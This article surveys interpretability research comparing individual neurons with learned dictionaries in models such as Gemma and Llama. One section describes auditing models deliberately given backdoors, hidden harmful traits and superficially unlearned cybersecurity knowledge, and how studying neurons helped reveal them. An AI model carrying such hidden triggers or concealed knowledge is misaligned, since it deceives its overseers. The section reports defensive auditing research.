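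Shabalin and Piotrowski also re-examined two computations that other teams had explained. Gurnee and colleagues had described character counts with dictionary items, each covering a range of counts. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight such items in layer 20 followed the responses of a single neuron. The 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had matching items in three transcoders. Removing those items' contributions reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

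In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the dictionary items that matched neurons were active only about a third as often as those neurons, on a subset of the same contexts. This could partly explain why dictionaries are considered cleaner. In an automated test of how well a judge could tell different units' examples apart, neurons did as well as dictionary items when the examples came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the full range.

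For these neurons, a dictionary may mainly be removing weak activations. Researchers could do this without a dictionary, and the sparsity result from Tigges and colleagues suggests that it would do little harm on ordinary text. But weak activations aren't necessarily noise. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's wider activations form several coherent groups, as we would expect from a neuron with a few minor functions.

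### What a second dictionary finds again

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied Paulo and Belrose's test to pairs of transcoders trained on one late layer of Gemma 3 4B. The two transcoders in each pair differed only in their starting weights. The last column of the table is the share of recurring items that match a neuron.

| Items in each dictionary | Items that recur in the second | Recurring items that match a neuron | Share |
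|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% |

Roughly 90% or more of the items that matched a neuron recurred. Among items that did not match one, about 9% of those in the smallest dictionary and 1% of those in the largest recurred. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring items, to 22,000, compared with the layer's 20,480 neuron poles. Most of the items that a larger dictionary adds are therefore ones that researchers cannot reliably find again.

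This helps to explain why Paulo and Belrose found so much disagreement between SAEs. It also gives us reason to trust the items that match neurons before the others. But the last row of the table is less favourable to neurons than the other rows, because over half of the recurring items, about 11,500, match no neuron. These might be real features that are spread over several neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that another type of transcoder also has many recurring items that match no neuron, and that they have not examined these. Some items that don't recur may also describe something real, since two dictionaries can divide the same curved feature differently.

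A second test gave similar results. The Jacobian of an MLP layer describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. The transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the real layer's, where 1 means identical. The items that match neurons also reached about 0.3 on their own, while all the others together reached about 0.05. A lookup table could give the right output for every input it lists and still respond wrongly to a small change. The other items may therefore help produce the right output without describing how the layer computes it.

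Some of the other items had barely changed during training. In one type of transcoder, their directions still had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting values, compared with about zero for the items that match neurons. In a second type, most active items had moved far from their starting values, whether or not they matched a neuron, which suggests that the training procedure accounts for part of the effect.

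The team then started a transcoder's items at the neurons' directions instead of random ones. After training, 92% of the items still had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start, and reconstruction was only slightly worse. Two very different dictionaries can therefore describe the same layer about equally well, which supports the view that dictionary training alone doesn't identify a unique list of features.

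### Predicting the model and rebuilding the layer

A description of a layer can fail by reproducing the layer's output inaccurately or by changing what the whole model predicts. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the first with the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a description that always gives the average output. They measured the second with the KL divergence.

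They kept only a small number of the most active neuron poles for each token (they recommend about 64), as a transcoder does with its items. At first the neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures, which matched an earlier report by Anthropic's researchers. The neurons' fraction of variance unexplained was above 1, so they approximated the output less accurately than its average would.

The team then corrected the combined output of the remaining neurons by multiplying it by one matrix. The matrix is the same for every token, so it adjusts what the neurons add but not what they detect. With this correction, the neurons changed the model's predictions less than the transcoders did, but the transcoders still reconstructed the layer's output much more accurately.

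These results are compatible because later layers may use only part of a layer's output. Suppose the true output is (2, 10), and later layers use only the first number. A description that gives (2, 0) has a squared error of 100 but leaves the prediction unchanged. One that gives (0, 10) has a squared error of only 4 but loses the number that later layers use. Some of what transcoders learn seems, like the second number here, to improve the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

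The comparison may overstate the neurons' advantage, though. The team trained the correction partly to reduce the KL divergence, while a transcoder normally learns only to reproduce the layer's output. The correction matrix is also large, with about 6.6 million entries for Gemma 3 4B. Giving the transcoders the same correction would show how much of the advantage comes from the neurons.

A related comparison used attribution graphs, which trace how units influence each other on a single prompt. A graph's replacement score measures how much of the influence on the answer passes through the chosen units instead of through an error term. With 10 to 100 units per token, neurons again scored lower than the Gemma Scope transcoders, but another type of transcoder did not score higher than neurons.

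### Two-word phrases

Dictionaries have their clearest advantage in detecting phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski first tried 113 classification tasks that other researchers had used to evaluate SAEs, and neurons did at least as well as all eight transcoders they tested. The dictionaries consistently did better only on tasks that involved detecting two-word phrases, which came from Gurnee and colleagues' study.

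They therefore collected 1,500 more phrases from web text and looked for the best neuron and the best dictionary item for each. The dictionary items did better, but the neurons still had an average AUC of 0.988. AUC is the probability that a unit is more active on a random example of the phrase than on a random example of something else, so 0.988 looks almost perfect.

The team then checked which text activated each unit most strongly. The top example contained the right phrase for 75.6% of the dictionary items but almost none of the neurons. A neuron can have a high AUC even if its top example lacks the phrase, because most phrases are very rare. Suppose a phrase appears once in 100,000 tokens, and a neuron is more active on it than on 98.8% of the other tokens. The neuron is still more active on about 1,200 other tokens than on the phrase.

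This is strong evidence that individual neurons in ordinary models don't stand for particular phrases. It agrees with the earlier finding that "social security" is easy to identify from three neurons in Pythia but not from any one of them. The 2026 result is more general because it covers many more phrases and newer models with gated neurons.

Neurons do better in mixture-of-experts models, probably because there are many more of them. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, the best neuron's top example contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases, still far below the dictionaries' figure for ordinary models. The router may account for part of the improvement, because it sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons.

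The phrase test doesn't show that the model uses these phrases as units. A dictionary with hundreds of thousands of items has room for many common word pairs, and dictionaries trained on random networks also contain items that are easy to describe. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents the phrases their transcoders detect. Researchers could test this by removing a phrase's direction and checking whether the model loses what it associates with the phrase.

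A dictionary also helped when Gemma 3 4B was asked to translate the Russian word for "red". No neuron in layer 22 was specific to red, but three neurons with several meanings each were active. The transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time into items that responded only to red. When one of these items was active, the corresponding neuron's activations formed a separate group from its unrelated ones, which suggests that the dictionary had found a real division in the neuron's behaviour.

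### Groups of neurons that recur

All these comparisons begin with a task or a concept that researchers chose, whereas *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, by Igor Shilov and colleagues, describes a search for groups of neurons that doesn't require choosing one first. The team ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million passages from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each passage, they estimated which five neurons in each layer most influenced the next word. They then grouped neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their individual frequencies.

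They tested the groups on another ten million passages. A group had to pass three tests within some set of layers:

- removing the group changes the prediction a lot;
- keeping the group and removing the other MLP neurons in those layers changes it only slightly;
- removing all the MLP neurons in those layers changes it a lot.

The last test rules out layers that don't matter for the passage, because any group would seem sufficient there. The team kept a few neurons switched on throughout because they were important for more than 20% of all passages.

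One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. On 8,000 passages ending in "an", removing these neurons changed the model's predictions greatly, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. For example, its top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial". Keeping the six neurons and four that are always on, while removing the other 86,000 or so in those layers, gave a divergence of only 0.053.

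Removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference, because the other five could replace it. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time would probably have concluded that none of them mattered. But in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups, but these explain only part of what the model does. With at most 128 neurons per group, 10.3% of the test passages had a group that passed all three tests in at least one layer. This fell to 3.3% when a group had to explain at least twelve layers. A random baseline reached 3% for at least one layer, so chance could account for a noticeable part of the 10.3%. Random groups probably pass sometimes because each passage allows many combinations of groups and layers.

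A passage can also count as explained when a group accounts for only one of the model's 32 layers. But the method considers only the last token of each passage and puts each neuron in one group at a time, so it must miss some groups. The 10.3% therefore measures what this search found and is not an upper limit on what small groups of neurons can do.

A language model sorted the groups by function and put 42.3% of them under common phrases, such as "each other", and only 3.7% under retrieving facts or computing something. Phrases can be the largest category even though single neurons did so badly on the phrase test, because that test looked for one neuron that recognises a complete phrase, while these groups mostly help to produce the next word of one. Several neurons can also do together what none of them does alone.

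### Detecting, steering and auditing

A unit can be useful without describing the model perfectly. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap chose for safety tasks were usually worse than trained classifiers at detection but roughly matched trained methods at steering. They needed no extra training or labels, and a Claude agent or a simple similarity search could choose them. Neurons are therefore most useful when nobody has yet collected examples of the behaviour.

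Another advantage of neurons is that they remain in place when developers train a model further, so researchers can compare each one before and after. A dictionary trained on the original model may no longer fit the updated one, and a new dictionary may contain different items even where the model hasn't changed.

Shone and Dunlap made this comparison in models that researchers had deliberately given hidden problems. Some had backdoors, which make a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. Others had learned broadly harmful behaviour from narrow training, or had acquired traits from training data that seemed unrelated to them. The training that introduced these problems mostly reused functions that neurons already had, and examining neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

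They also examined public models from which developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, a process called unlearning. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, apparently through mechanisms that resemble backdoors. Studying neurons helped them see how this happened. Only asking the models questions might have missed the difference, since a model would give wrong answers whether the knowledge was hidden or removed.

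### Networks trained to have few connections

Researchers can also try to train models whose neurons are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training. Each neuron then has only a few connections, whereas a neuron in an ordinary transformer can read from every coordinate of the residual stream.

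Weight sparsity also gives the coordinates of the residual stream a special role, which in theory they lack in an ordinary model. Rotating the stream in a weight-sparse model would make most of the zero weights nonzero. Researchers therefore have a reason to look for meanings in the original coordinates as well as in the neurons.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on that task. What remained often contained neurons and stream coordinates corresponding to natural concepts, with a few simple connections between them. Leo Gao (2025) adds in a LessWrong summary that these circuits apply to a whole task, unlike an attribution graph, which applies to one example.

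Sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable, and the team had difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, has about 8 billion weights. For now, weight-sparse models are more useful for studying how a network could organise its computation than for replacing ordinary models.

A neuron whose role is clear in one task may also have a different role in another. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* addresses this problem with an automated method for explaining individual weights across all of a model's training text. This is a stricter standard than explaining a circuit for one task.

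### Small circuits that the model may not use

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' main experiment with small models trained on simple stories. The weight-sparse models usually had smaller circuits than ordinary models, and the circuits looked readable. But Drori found several signs that the circuits didn't match what the full models were doing.

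Pruning can evidently assemble a mechanism from the available parts, as well as find one that already exists. The original task was to supply the pronoun in sentences such as "when Rita went outside, she". Drori replaced the correct answers with "is" for male names and "when" for female names, a nonsense rule that no model would have learned from stories. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, with only about 30 units, compared with about 10 for the real task.

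Pruning could also change what a unit represented. In one full model, a unit activated positively on male names, but after pruning it activated negatively on female names instead. Someone who labelled the unit from the pruned circuit would have described the original model wrongly.

A third test used prompts with two people, where the correct pronoun matched the first person's gender. The two people always had opposite genders in the prompts used for pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by predicting the pronoun that didn't match the second person. The full model was right on 81% of prompts where both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on this shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits relied on it and were almost always wrong on those prompts.

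Drori makes clear that these results are a serious problem for the pruning procedure, but not for weight-sparse training. The two studies also treated removed units differently. Drori set them to zero because this produced smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for the simple pronoun task would then have had around 100 units.

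A reader of Drori's post suspected that the recent work on neurons has a similar problem, but had not checked. The reader's concern was that large effects outside a circuit can cancel out. Suppose four neurons add 5, −5, 4 and −2 to a model's preference for the right answer, for a total of 2. A circuit containing only the last two also gives 2, so its faithfulness is perfect. The two neurons outside the circuit add up to 0, so the circuit's completeness is perfect too. Yet removing only the second neuron, which is outside the circuit, would raise the preference from 2 to 7. The reader recommends removing many different subsets of neurons, including some chosen to make the circuit fail.

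Arora and colleagues' circuits are probably less vulnerable to this than Drori's, because they chose the neurons with the highest estimated effects instead of searching for the set with the best final score. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than pruned circuits for a similar reason. However, Arora's team would have left out a neuron that added −5, so their circuits can miss neurons that count against the right answer. Shilov and colleagues tested their groups on new passages, but they also tried many combinations of layers for each group, which gives cancellation more chances to improve the results. Both studies would benefit from testing random subsets.

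### Choosing a unit

The better unit depends on where in the model researchers are looking and what they are looking for.

| Layer or type of feature | Better unit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common features in late layers | Neurons | The most active and repeatable dictionary items mostly match neurons anyway |
| Early layers | Unclear, perhaps dictionary items | Few items match neurons there |
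| Subject-verb agreement | About equal | Circuits of similar size and faithfulness |
| Addition and character counts | Neurons | The important dictionary items mostly follow single neurons |
| Two-word phrases | Dictionary items | 75.6% of top examples match, against almost none for neurons in ordinary models |
| Specific concepts such as "red" | Dictionary items, in one case study | They separate meanings that several neurons share |
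| Changes during further training | Neurons | The same units exist before and after |

The entry for early layers is the least certain. A lack of matching items there could mean that early neurons each have several meanings, which would fit the evidence from phrases. It could also mean that dictionaries describe those layers poorly. The repeated training runs used only a late layer, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

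For mixture-of-experts models, the choice between neurons and learned dictionaries is partly practical. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend not using transcoders on these models. They advise against transcoders less than four times as wide as the layer they imitate, and mixture-of-experts layers have so many neurons that a transcoder that wide would be enormous.
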